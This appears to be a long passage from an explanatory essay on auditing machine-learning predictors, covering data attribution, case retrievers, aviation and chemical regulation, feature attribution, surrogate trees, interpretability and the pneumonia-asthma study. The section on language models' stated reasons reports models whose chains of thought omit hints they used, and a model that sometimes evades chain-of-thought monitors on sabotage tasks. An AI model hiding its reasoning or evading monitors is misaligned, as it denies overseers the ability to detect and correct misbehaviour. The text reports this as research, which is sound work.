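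For large language models, the results are much less clear. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes recent findings that influence estimates can correspond only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes how BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, finds the supporting documents better than gradient methods do on some benchmarks and worse on others.

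Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether influential training examples contain what the model needed to learn. They trained pairs of small language models, one on a full collection of text and the other on the same text without the sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They then took the questions that only the full model got right, where the removed sentences had probably made the difference, and counted how many of the ten most influential sentences came from the removed set.

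For sentences like "there are few cars", up to 86% did. For reflexives such as "himself", the best method reached 30%, while BM25 found them every time. For facts, the best results were 35% with one text collection and 26% with Wikipedia. Most of the influential Wikipedia sentences mentioned only one of the two things in the fact, such as Paris but not France, so an auditor who asked for the source of "Paris is the capital of France" would mostly get sentences that don't state it. Sindlinger and colleagues regard many of these sentences as indirect support, which is reasonable, since a model can learn something about Paris from any sentence that mentions it.

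None of these experiments traced an expert's verdict. A verdict may be easier to trace back to a few hundred careful labels than to billions of words, but someone would have to test that.

### Pairing a network with a case retriever

An older approach leaves the network unchanged and adds a second program that explains its predictions by finding similar labelled cases. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, call the result a twin system. In their example, a network predicts house prices. The second program uses weights extracted from the network to search its training data for similar houses, and shows a few of them with their prices.

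They say this works only if the network is reasonably accurate, the extracted weights reflect what it does, and users know enough to see how the retrieved cases relate to the new one. They checked 1,102 search results and found 34 papers describing true twin systems, 21 of them unique. They also criticise the field for largely ignoring tests with users.

A research group in South Korea developed one way to extract the weights, called sensitivity. It sets one input to zero in every labelled case and averages how much the network's predictions change. For the first hand-written network, which gives the patient at 39.1 °C a score of 67, the average is 10 points for temperature and 19 for breathing, in the rescaled units. A retriever with these weights picks the patient with 38.5 °C and 25 breaths as the nearest case. That patient scored 45 and could wait, so the case retrieved to explain the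 verdict "see now" has the opposite verdict.

The second hand-written network gives the same nine scores, so it has the same sensitivities and the retriever picks the same patient. But this network gives the new patient 45, which means "wait". Because the same case is retrieved for opposite verdicts, it can't have determined either of them, even though it looks like a perfect explanation for this one.

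Poché and colleagues warn that showing a case with a different prediction confuses users. A developer could show only cases whose verdict matches the network's. For the first network, the retriever would then pick the patient who scored 65. This looks more convincing but hides the closest case, which a sceptical nurse would most want to see.

Measuring similarity inside the network brings the retriever closer to what the network computes, although the choice of layer still matters. An auditor can test any retriever by removing the cases it finds from the training data, retraining from the same starting point, and checking how much the verdict changes. The auditor then repeats the test, this time removing equally similar cases that the retriever did not choose. If removing the retrieved cases changes the verdict no more than removing the others, they aren't the cause of the verdict, though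 they may still be useful to a nurse as examples of similar patients.

### Dividing a decision among the training cases

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, try to assign every training case an exact share of a decision. They keep the trained network's last hidden layer and fit a linear model from its values to the known payoffs of each possible action. If φ(x) is the list of values in that layer for an input x, then case *i* has the weight

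αᵢ(x) = φ(xᵢ)ᵀ G⁻¹ φ(x), where G = Σ φ(xⱼ)φ(xⱼ)ᵀ

and the fitted value of an action is Σ αᵢ(x) · rᵢ, where rᵢ is the action's payoff in case *i*. The weights in the table for the nurse's weighted sum follow from this formula, with φ consisting of 1, T and B.

The shares add up exactly to the linear model's score, not the network's. The two models chose the same action on 99.2% of test inputs in an electricity-bidding task, 98.3% in a task based on census incomes and 95.3% in one based on credit-card customers. The researchers wrote the formulas that produced the payoffs, so these tasks test the method on constructed labels, not expert verdicts.

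The weights are harder to interpret as the relevance of precedents. In the theory that Yan and colleagues start from, a past case's relevance can vary but can't be negative. All 250 bidding inputs they examined had some negative weights, and on average 44% of the weights were negative. They conclude that the sums are still valid, but the weights can't be used directly as measures of relevance.

A short list of cases can also mislead a reader into expecting the opposite of the model's decision. In their worked example, the model scores a low bid 7.99 points above a medium one. They show three cases that support the low bid and three that oppose it, and together these six contribute 0.70 points towards the medium bid. The remaining cases, more than 13,000, contribute 8.70 points towards the low bid.

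In a smaller artificial task with 500 training cases, Yan and colleagues also removed the ten strongest supporting cases and refitted the linear model. The effect was no clearer than that of removing ten cases at random. One likely reason is that the remaining cases already imply much the same answer, as with the nurse's score of 95. Yan and colleagues didn't retrain the network, so the experiment doesn't show what effect that would have.

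A list of sensible cases is weak evidence that a network has learned anything from them. The researchers also took the 30 cases with the largest weights and checked whether most of that weight favoured the correct action. It did for 94.5% of inputs with the trained network, and for 88.5% with an untrained network whose parameters were still random, although the untrained network's fitted scores were almost unrelated to the true ones.

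An auditor could instead rank cases by how much they contribute to the choice between two actions. A case's contribution is its weight times the difference between its payoffs for the two actions. This ranking is sensitive to errors in the payoffs. When Yan and colleagues added random errors to the payoffs, with a fifth of the payoffs' normal spread, the weights stayed the same and the linear model still agreed with the network on 96.4% of inputs. But the top 30 cases before and after had an overlap of only 0.69, which is the number of cases on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

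### What aviation means by traceability

In software engineering, traceability usually means a chain of documents. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, developers link each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. An auditor can follow these links from a requirement to check that someone implemented and tested it, or back from a line of code to find out why it is there.

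The nurse's tree fits this scheme well. A requirement to see anyone breathing more than 30 times a minute leads to one comparison in the code and to tests at 30 and 31 breaths. A network's code is a general routine for multiplying and adding, and the same code would work for an unrelated task, such as recognising birds. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, and no requirement explains why a trained weight is 0.37 rather than 0.41.

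Standard measures of test coverage are also much less informative for neural networks. For the most critical software, DO-178C requires tests that exercise every decision in the code, but a handful of inputs may run every line of a network's code while leaving almost all of its possible behaviour untested.

Aviation bodies have been working on this mismatch for years. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, are jointly developing a standard that would allow machine-learned components in safety-critical systems. SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) set out what the standard would need. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) described the development process that was to form its core.

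EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September that year. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation for a meeting of the US aviation regulator, gave a target publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE planned supporting material for June 2027, along with a study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

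The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) moved part of the traceability chain from code to data in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. It asks applicants to record where their data came from and trace the data through every processing step, including labelling. It also expects them to show that the data are complete and representative, and that the test data are independent of the training data.

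If a label turns out to be wrong, these records show who supplied it, which other labels came from the same source and which versions of the network used them. They can't show which case caused a verdict, but for a recall they may be more useful than an uncertain influence score.

### Rules, analogues and models in chemical safety

Chemical regulators already use all three approaches, often for the same substance. Most of the labels are results of laboratory tests, and experts add their judgement at particular points.

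Cramer, Ford and Hall published a decision tree in 1978 that sorts chemicals by likely toxicity when swallowed. It has 33 yes-or-no questions, mostly about chemical structure. The first is whether the substance is a normal constituent of the body. The answers lead to one of three classes, from low to high concern. An assessor can follow each path, but the questions come from the three toxicologists' knowledge, not from a training set.

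The exposure limits attached to the classes are easier to trace to cases. Munro and colleagues derived them in 1996 from studies of 613 substances. For each class, they estimated the dose below which only 5% of substances would have their highest dose without an observed effect. They divided this by a safety factor of 100 and multiplied it by a body weight of 60 kg. In the class of lowest concern, the dose was 3 mg per kilogram a day:

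3 mg ÷ 100 × 60 = 1.8 mg a day

The limit for the class of highest concern is 0.09 mg. The middle class contained only 28 substances, so an error in one of their studies could matter far more than an error among the 448 in the highest class.

Read-across, which judges an untested chemical by similar tested ones, is closer to interpolation. The assessor names these analogues, so anyone can look up the studies, but resemblance alone doesn't show that two chemicals have similar effects. Ethylene glycol and propylene glycol differ by one small group of atoms. The body turns ethylene glycol into acids that can destroy the kidneys. It turns propylene glycol, a food additive, mainly into lactic acid, which it produces anyway. The European Chemicals Agency therefore expects assessors to provide the data for the analogues and explain scientifically why a similar structure should lead to a similar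 effect.

Statistical models learn from many chemicals how structure relates to test results. They can cover substances that have no close analogue, but their predictions may be hard to trace, for the same reasons as a neural network's.

ICH M7, an international guideline on impurities that may damage DNA and are found in medicines, requires two complementary methods to predict the result of a test for mutations in bacteria when there are no adequate test results. One method must use expert rules and the other must be statistical. If neither finds a concern, the manufacturer doesn't need to run the test. If they conflict or give no clear answer, an expert can review the evidence and explain the conclusion.

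Combining the rules with the statistical model helps because the two methods have different weaknesses. A rule identifies a part of the molecule that chemists know to be reactive, while the statistical model may find a pattern that nobody has written a rule for. But the two are less independent than they seem if both rely on the same published tests. An incorrect test result could then affect both, and their agreement would hide the error.

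The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed five principles for such models in 2004. A model should have:

1. a defined effect that it predicts
2. an unambiguous algorithm
3. a defined range of chemicals to which it applies
4. suitable measures of fit, robustness and predictive accuracy
5. an explanation of the mechanism, if possible

These principles are mainly about whether to trust the model. The OECD's 2023 assessment framework added checks on individual predictions. The assessor asks whether the input was correct, whether the chemical is within the model's range, whether the prediction is reliable and whether it suits the regulatory decision. To judge reliability, the assessor also looks at how well the model predicts results for similar chemicals that laboratories have tested.

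The OECD therefore requires more than good average performance on test cases, but it doesn't require an exact account of which training chemicals caused a prediction. Similar tested chemicals serve as a local check on the model, whether or not they influenced its weights. Under ICH M7, a manufacturer that disputes a warning can also test the impurity in bacteria, and a negative result from a properly conducted test overrules the prediction.

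## Why neural networks are hard to explain

Knowing which cases a network learned from doesn't tell an auditor how the network gets from a temperature and a breathing rate to a verdict. People disagree about whether anyone can find that out. Some, including Rudin, think neural networks are inherently opaque, so organisations should use something else for serious decisions. Others think networks are opaque because we lack good tools for explaining them, which researchers are gradually building.

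The first hand-written network for the nurse's patients shows, on a small scale, what makes larger networks hard to explain. The difficulty isn't the arithmetic, since the network has seven working hidden units and anyone with a calculator can follow it.

### Where the opacity comes from

One reason is that a network can spread a feature over many units. Temperature feeds into five of the seven hidden units, and so does breathing rate. No unit represents "has a fever", so someone who wants to know how a fever affects the network's prediction has to look at five units together.

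A unit can also respond to several features. The unit r(T + B − 1) gives 0.4 both for a patient with 40 °C and 29 breaths a minute and for one with 39.1 °C and 35 breaths, so you can't tell from its value whether the fever or the breathing was worse.

Large networks may take this much further. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the superposition hypothesis, which is that a network can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction. For example, two units can hold three features with these directions:

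- first feature: (1, 0)
- second feature: (−0.5, 0.87)
- third feature: (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, later layers multiply each of the two units' values by the matching component of that feature's direction, add the results and replace a negative sum with zero. If only the first feature is present, its result is 1 and the other two are 0. If the first two are present together, each gives only 0.5. The scheme works well if features rarely occur together, but the first unit responds to all three, so its value alone is not very informative.

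Networks with different weights can also compute the same function. In the nurse's network, 45 + 20r(T) − 15r(−T) gives the same result as 30 + 15r(T + 1) + 5r(T) for every patient with a temperature of at least 37 °C. The first version has a unit that subtracts points for temperatures below 38.5 °C, whereas the units in the second only add points, starting at 37 °C and adding them faster above 38.5 °C. An auditor who has worked out what each unit does may therefore have to start again when the developer retrains the network, even if no verdict changes.

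Finally, training doesn't require the network's internal steps to match human concepts, because the loss only compares the network's scores with the nurse's. If a mixture of fever and breathing that no nurse has a word for reduces the loss, the network will learn to use it. A network might still learn the expert's concepts because they are useful, and the best way to find out whether it does is to train one on cases whose rules are known.

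### The welfare-benefit experiments

Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, did this with an invented benefit for pensioners who visit their spouse in hospital. A claimant has to meet six conditions:

1. be of pensionable age (60 for women, 65 for men)
2. have paid at least four of the last five contributions
3. be married to the patient
4. not be absent from the UK
5. have no more than £3,000 in capital
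6. live within a certain distance of the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or beyond it if the patient is an out-patient

The labels came from these rules, not from experts. Bench-Capon trained three networks on 2,400 cases, half of them eligible. He added 52 irrelevant inputs to the 12 that mattered. The networks classified 98.75% to 99.25% of 2,000 new cases correctly.

He then varied the claimant's age while keeping the other five conditions satisfied. Two of the networks awarded the benefit at almost any age. The third took age into account but was far too lenient, and it set the age thresholds for men and women 15 years apart instead of five. All three ignored the distance condition. Steging lists the age and distance conditions in *Arguments, rules and cases in law* as the ones expected to be hardest for a network, because the effect of one input depends on another.

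The networks could ignore two of the six conditions and still be accurate because most ineligible claimants failed several. Bench-Capon had generated 200 cases to fail each condition and filled in the other inputs at random. If each of the other conditions also fails half the time, a network that uses only four conditions correctly rejects the 800 cases designed to fail those four and 375 of the remaining 400. That leaves 25 errors in 2,400 cases, or about 99% accuracy.

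Accuracy fell to between 72% and 77% when every ineligible test case failed only one condition. A network that applied four of the conditions perfectly would have scored 83% on an evenly balanced test, so these networks had probably learned those four imperfectly too.

Bench-Capon then retrained the networks on this harder kind of case. One never learned them properly, but the other two now scored about 98% on the harder test. These two still awarded the benefit 15 years too early, though with the correct gap between men and women. On the ordinary test, the network with one hidden layer scored 99.25% both before and after retraining, so that test did not show that its reasoning had improved.

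Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software and added larger training sets. They also measured accuracy on the two difficult conditions separately. The table shows the averages over 50 runs for networks with one hidden layer:

| Training cases | Ordinary test | One failure per ineligible case | Age and sex | Distance |
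|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 2,400 with one failure | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 with one failure | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

Rejecting everyone would score 57.5% on the age-and-sex test and 50% on the distance test, so even the networks trained on 50,000 ordinary cases learned little about either condition. The networks trained on 2,400 better-chosen cases learned much more. But they scored 96.1% on the ordinary test, compared with 99.8% for the networks trained on 50,000 ordinary cases, so an auditor who used only that test would choose the networks with the worse reasoning.

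Steging and colleagues found the same problem with a real law, Dutch tort law, which determines when someone must pay for damage. They described each case with ten yes-or-no facts. Networks trained on 500 cases got 98% to 99% of ordinary test cases right, but often predicted liability when the law wouldn't have attributed the act to the person. Steging and colleagues report an error rate of 87.5% on these cases, although their reported accuracies of 91% to 94% on the same test imply a rate between a half and three quarters. When the training data covered all 1,024 possible combinations of facts, networks with one or two hidden layers made no mistakes.

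Results were better for the right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights. Steging, Renooij and Verheij, in *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*, generated 5,000 cases from rules that legal experts had helped to write. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the networks scored 99.5 overall and at least 93 on each of the five legal issues. Training on cases with a single failed issue raised the lowest score from 93 to 98. It also tended to help when the researchers had corrupted up to about 40% of the facts, which is encouraging for work with real records.

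Together, the experiments show that networks can learn an expert's conditions, but ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal whether they have. Bench-Capon's remedy requires already knowing the conditions. He thinks real claims might resemble the better training cases, since people who fail every condition are unlikely to apply, but a builder can't count on that. If nobody fully knows a nurse's rules, the builder can test only the parts she can state.

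### Dividing a verdict among the inputs

Feature attribution measures how much each input contributed to a verdict. SHAP, one of the most common methods, uses Shapley values from game theory. It starts from a baseline, replaces the baseline values with the patient's one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each input changes the score.

The patient at 39.1 °C and 29 breaths a minute scores 67, and the baseline patient, at 37 °C and 15 breaths, scored 10. Changing the temperature first adds 18 points and changing it after the breathing rate adds 21, so its share is the average, 19.5. The share for breathing rate is 37.5, and the two shares add up to the full difference of 57. If the baseline is instead the patient at 38.5 °C and 25 breaths, the shares are 8 for temperature and 14 for breathing rate. Both answers are correct, so an auditor has to know which baseline the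 software used. SHAP usually averages over many baseline cases.

In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij checked whether attribution would have exposed the faults in the welfare-benefit networks. They used SHAP and LIME, the latter of which fits a weighted sum to the network's behaviour around a single case. For the networks trained on 2,400 ordinary cases, SHAP exposed the problem. Sex and patient type were missing from the 20 most important inputs, and distance mattered no more than the irrelevant inputs.

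For networks trained on 50,000 ordinary cases, the relevant inputs ranked highly in the charts, apart from sex, which matters only between the ages of 60 and 65. But these networks were right only 64% of the time on the distance test. They had learned that distance and patient type mattered, but not how the two combine. Steging and colleagues conclude that a list of the right inputs doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

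Attribution can also mislead about a single patient. The second hand-written network gives the patient at 39.1 °C a score of 45, the same as the patient with 38.5 °C and 25 breaths a minute. If the second patient is the baseline, temperature and breathing both get a share of zero for the first. But two more breaths a minute would raise the first patient's score to 52 and change the verdict to "see now", so a nurse who concluded from the zero share that breathing doesn't matter for this patient would be wrong.

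Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this is a general problem. Their theorem covers methods with two properties that SHAP and a popular alternative, Integrated Gradients, share:

- The shares add up to the difference from the baseline.
- If the inputs have separate, additive effects, each share depends only on that input's own effect.

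Suppose an auditor wants to know whether raising an input would raise or lower the score. For any flexible enough model type, including most useful neural networks, two models can respond to that input in opposite ways near the patient's values even though the input gets the same share of the score in both. A rule based on the share alone therefore can't be guaranteed to do better than guessing. The theorem is about the worst case, and attribution works well for a simple weighted sum.

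Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing, both at telling which way to change an input and whether the network was sensitive to it. LIME and gradient-based methods sometimes did better on simple tables, but no method did better on images. They recommend testing the network directly. To find out whether breathing matters for a patient, an auditor can run the network with 27, 28, 30, 31 and 32 breaths and compare the scores. This takes little compute and is exact for the inputs tested, but an auditor with 159 inputs can't try every combination.

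Correlated inputs cause another problem. If fever and pulse nearly always rise together, one network may rely mostly on fever and an equally accurate one mostly on pulse. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of such inputs can at once reflect each individual network, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order. In the extreme case, retraining reverses the order half the time. They recommend averaging the shares over at least 25 models and reporting a tie if there is no clear difference. The average describes the models as a group, but an auditor may need to know about the one the hospital uses. The problem is not limited to neural networks, since they also found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets using groups of decision trees.

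For images, attribution methods usually produce a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested such maps by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones and, separately, by training a network on randomly shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. A map that explains what a network has learned should look very different after either change.

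Maps based on the plain gradient passed, as did those from GradCAM. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed when the weights became random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network. Integrated Gradients was in between. The signs of its shares changed almost immediately, but the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. A doctor who sees a tumour's outline highlighted could take it as evidence that the network had found the tumour. Passing these tests is only a minimum requirement, since the plain gradient passed them but did no better than guessing on images in Bilodeau and colleagues' tests.

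### Copying the network into a tree

A surrogate tree describes all of a network's verdicts instead of just one. Trepan, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik developed in the mid-1990s, builds one by questioning the network:

1. Run the network on the training cases and use its verdicts as the labels, ignoring the expert's.
2. At each branch, make up extra inputs that satisfy all the questions leading there, and run the network on those too.
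3. Choose the question that best separates the network's verdicts. It can take the form "are at least two of these three conditions true?"
4. Next, extend the branch where more questions could remove the most disagreement with the network, and stop when the tree reaches a size limit.

The made-up inputs are the main advantage, because the network can label as many of them as the builder wants. When an ordinary tree is built, the number of labelled cases available shrinks with each question, and there may be only a handful left for the last ones.

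Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the tree and the network give the same verdict. It doesn't measure whether the verdict is correct, and it depends on which inputs the builder tests. The tree built from the nine labelled patients agrees with the first hand-written network on all nine, but on only 88% of patients spread evenly over the table's range of temperatures and breathing rates. They disagree, for example, on the patient at 39.1 °C, who waits according to the tree but should be seen now according to the network.

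Questioning the network gives a better tree of the same size:

1. Is the temperature over 38.5 °C?
2. If yes, see now if the patient takes more than 23 breaths a minute.
3. If no, see now if the patient takes more than 28.5.

This tree has a fidelity of 93% over the same range and gives the patient at 39.1 °C the same verdict as the network. The 7% of cases where the two disagree are all near the network's cutoff. For example, the tree gives a patient with 38.6 °C and 24 breaths "see now", while the network's score is 44, which means "wait". The network lets faster breathing make up for a lower fever, so its cutoff is a sloping line, which the tree approximates with steps. A surrogate is therefore least reliable for borderline patients, where a nurse would most want an explanation. Adding questions to the tree makes the steps smaller but also makes the tree harder to read.

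A surrogate is still useful for finding large faults. Both of this tree's questions about breathing treat slow breathing as a reason to wait, and an experienced nurse would object to that immediately. She could then run the network on a patient who takes four breaths a minute and confirm that it makes the same mistake.

### Features and circuits inside the network

Attribution and surrogates treat the network as a sealed box. Mechanistic interpretability instead tries to work out what happens inside it. If superposition is right, the meaningful parts are directions rather than units, and researchers look for them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, wider network that rewrites a layer's values **x** as a sum of learned directions **d**ⱼ:

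**x** ≈ Σ zⱼ**d**ⱼ

Training makes the sum close to **x** while keeping nearly all the strengths zⱼ at zero. People or a language model then give each direction a name, such as "legal terminology", based on the inputs that activate it.

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether these directions are the right ones. They made artificial data from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions. The fourth recovered 43%. Yet all four accounted for 71% of the variation in the data, which would normally suggest success. They recovered the common directions and missed almost all the rare ones. An auditor most needs the rare ones, because ordinary tests are most likely to miss how a network behaves on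 rare patients.

With a real language model, nobody knows the true directions. So Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with versions in which part of the autoencoder stayed at or near its random starting values. The restricted versions did almost as well on the standard measures:

| Measure | Normal | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Variation accounted for | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions fit the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
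| Finding known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

One of the restricted designs let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so it could still learn a good deal. The result shows that high scores on these measures are weak evidence that the normal autoencoders found anything real, though they may have. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) similarly reports that autoencoders applied to language models with random weights, which have learned nothing, can produce features that seem about as interpretable as those from trained models.

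Circuit analysis goes further by tracing how features affect each other as the model produces an answer. Researchers can then test the proposed path by suppressing a feature and checking whether the answer changes as expected. A successful test is much stronger evidence than a plausible name for a feature. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced circuits in one of the company's Claude models and reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the circuits showed only part of what the model did. The result also doesn't show how much of the model's behaviour the method can explain, because the researchers chose the prompts and nobody knows how to count a model's behaviour.

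These results support some of the optimism about better tools, because ten years earlier no one could have traced even one such path through a model of that size. But an auditor can't yet use them to rule out a hidden fault, because a confirmed circuit shows one way the network reached an answer, and the network may use other paths for the next input.

### A language model's stated reasons

Language models can also produce explanations in words. Many now write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a model grades an essay and its chain of thought mentions weak evidence, the auditor has a reason that anyone can understand.

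A language model's explanation of its answer comes from the same calculations as the answer, and may not include everything that affected it. For example, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude added 36 and 59, and found that one path estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, Claude described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school.

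In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers put hints about the answer into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers showed that it had used a hint, its chain of thought mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. For a model that grades essays, a hint might be the name of a famous university at the top of the essay.

Newer models are not necessarily better in this respect. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its misbehaviour is harder to detect by reading its chain of thought. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. It could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when asked to carry out sabotage tasks.

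The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and the overview gives no figures for the decrease. OpenAI also found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and suggests that evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. A model may need to write out its intermediate steps to get a difficult task right, so the text is more likely to reflect how it reached its answer. Many expert verdicts are quick judgements, which a model could probably make without writing anything down. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods besides reading the chain of thought.

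Developers' design choices could make a model's stated reasons less informative. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm about looped Transformers, which pass their internal values through the same layers several times, so a model can do more of its work without writing it down. The experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody can read a model's reasoning steps. If they are right, developers partly choose how opaque their models are, and models could become more opaque even as the tools for looking inside them improve.

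An auditor can still treat a stated reason as a hypothesis and test it. If the grader's chain of thought cites weak evidence as the reason for a low score, the auditor can strengthen the evidence in the essay, change nothing else and run the model again. If the score stays the same, the stated reason was probably not the real one. The auditor should also change things that the chain of thought doesn't mention, such as the name of the university.

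### Readable rules about unreadable inputs

Defenders of networks reply that trees and logical rules are often no clearer. A decision tree for photographs could test whether pixel 4,112 is darker than 0.37. Anyone can follow that test, but no doctor could say whether it is sensible. The decision diagrams for collision avoidance had the same problem, because they tested single bits of a code.

This argument is good for images, sound and text, but much weaker for the nurse's patients or the welfare benefit, where each input already means something to the expert. The argument also suggests a compromise in which a network turns the raw input into something meaningful and a readable method makes the decision.

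Prototype networks do this with stored examples. Rudin and several colleagues introduced a well-known one for recognising birds in 2019. It works like this:

1. A neural network turns each part of the photograph into a list of numbers.
2. The program measures how close each part is to a set of prototypes, which are parts of training photographs, such as the head of a particular cardinal.
3. It keeps the best match for each prototype.
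4. A weighted sum of the matches gives a score for each species.

The explanation is that this part of the bird looks like that part of a known bird. Unlike matches found by a retriever added afterwards, these matches are part of the calculation and determine the verdict. But closeness is still measured inside the network, and as with any such distance, people can misread why two parts match. Other researchers showed in 2021 that changes people can't see, such as those from image compression, can alter the similarity scores. The first step of the calculation is therefore as opaque as before, although people can read the last two.

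Trees built on a network's features have the same weakness if the features have no names, because a question like "is feature 212 above 0.6?" is no better than one about a pixel. An autoencoder can suggest a name, but Korznikov and colleagues' results are a reason to test that name further before trusting it.

In the most promising version for auditing, experts first name and label the features. Suppose a network processes a recording of an emergency call and estimates whether the caller is short of breath, confused or in pain. A small decision tree then uses these estimates to rate how urgent the call is. The nurse can listen to the recording, correct "not confused" to "confused" and see whether the rating changes as it should. If the rating was wrong, she can also tell whether the error came from the network's estimates or the tree's rules.

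This requires the nurse to label each feature as well as the urgency, so each recording takes longer to label. It also limits the predictor to features she can name, and she may be responding to something in the caller's voice that isn't on the list. The network's estimate of confusion could also partly reflect something else, such as the caller's age, if that helped it predict urgency during training. The builder can check for this by testing the network on recordings of confused and lucid callers of every age, the same way Bench-Capon checked his networks.

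## What readable predictors cost in accuracy, and whether people catch the errors

A small tree that rates emergency calls is only worth having if it is about as accurate as a network and the nurse who reads it notices when it is wrong. People disagree about both. Many developers assume that a model simple enough to read must be less accurate, while Rudin thinks this usually isn't true for tables of meaningful inputs. Supporters of readable models tend to assume that people who can read a model will find its faults, but researchers have tested this much less often than the claim about accuracy.

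The asthma pattern mentioned earlier comes from a study of pneumonia patients in the 1990s, which bears on both arguments.

### Eight methods on the same patients

In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) used the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia from 78 American hospitals to find patients at low enough risk to be treated at home. They built models with eight methods on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352, of whom 11% died. The models predicted deaths in hospital rather than doctors' judgements, so the study is only indirect evidence about how well such models can imitate a doctor.

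Cooper and colleagues used each method to select the patients with the lowest predicted risk of death, for example the lowest 30%, and counted how many of them died. An ordinary accuracy score would have been of little use, because predicting that everyone survives is right 89% of the time. For every share from 10% to 60%, the eight methods' error rates were within one percentage point of each other. At 30%, all of them were below 1.5%.

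The models differed much more in size. The table leaves out an ordinary logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability), which used 20 findings:

| Method | Findings used | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Small logistic regression | 9 | 10 |
| Bayesian network | 6 | 111 |
| Tree with graded branches | 20 | 127 |
| Simple Bayesian calculation | 20 | 136 |
| If-then rules (average of six lists) | 41 | 475 |
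| Neural network | 46 | about 600 |
| Nearest neighbours | 46 | 620,362 |

The nearest-neighbour figure is so high because it includes every stored value. The method looked up the 400 most similar patients and used the share who had died as its prediction.

One percentage point is a large difference when the error rates are this low. Cooper and colleagues repeated the test for the neural network and nearest neighbours on many random splits of the data. Among the 30% of patients that each method rated safest, an average of 0.9% died for the network and 1.5% for nearest neighbours. In a test set of this size, that is about 12 deaths compared with 20. However, the nearest-neighbour program weighted all its inputs equally, a known weakness that is easy to improve.

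Most of the other differences were too small for the study to measure reliably. Cooper and colleagues estimated that showing a reliable difference between logistic regression and each of the other methods would take between 27,000 and 2.6 million patients, depending on the method and the share of patients it picked out. The study shows that any advantage the network had over logistic regression was small, though it doesn't prove that the methods were equally good.

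Clinical experts had also chosen the 46 findings beforehand from more than 250 and divided measurements such as sodium level into medically meaningful ranges. This probably helped the simple models most, because a neural network can learn such ranges from the data.

### The asthma rule

When the team considered using the models on real patients, the rule learner had produced a rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia, although doctors consider asthma a serious extra risk. Rich Caruana, who worked on the study, later described this in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015).

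The pattern was really in the data, and intensive treatment probably explains much of it. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) adds the doctors' suggestion that people with asthma notice breathing trouble earlier and get to hospital sooner. This was the doctors' best guess and nobody tested it, though it is convincing.

Cooper and colleagues had records only for people in hospital, so they had to assume, as they stated, that anyone with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption failed for patients with asthma, whose low risk depended on being in hospital.

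The team decided not to use the network, although it was the most accurate model. Nobody had seen the asthma pattern in the network, but the team reasoned that it must have learned the pattern if the rule learner had. They could have dealt with asthma, for example by retraining the network without those patients, but they worried that the network might have learned similar patterns that the rules had missed. For instance, pregnant women might also have looked safe because they got extra care. The team chose logistic regression, which had learned the same thing about asthma, because they could correct it by changing one weight.

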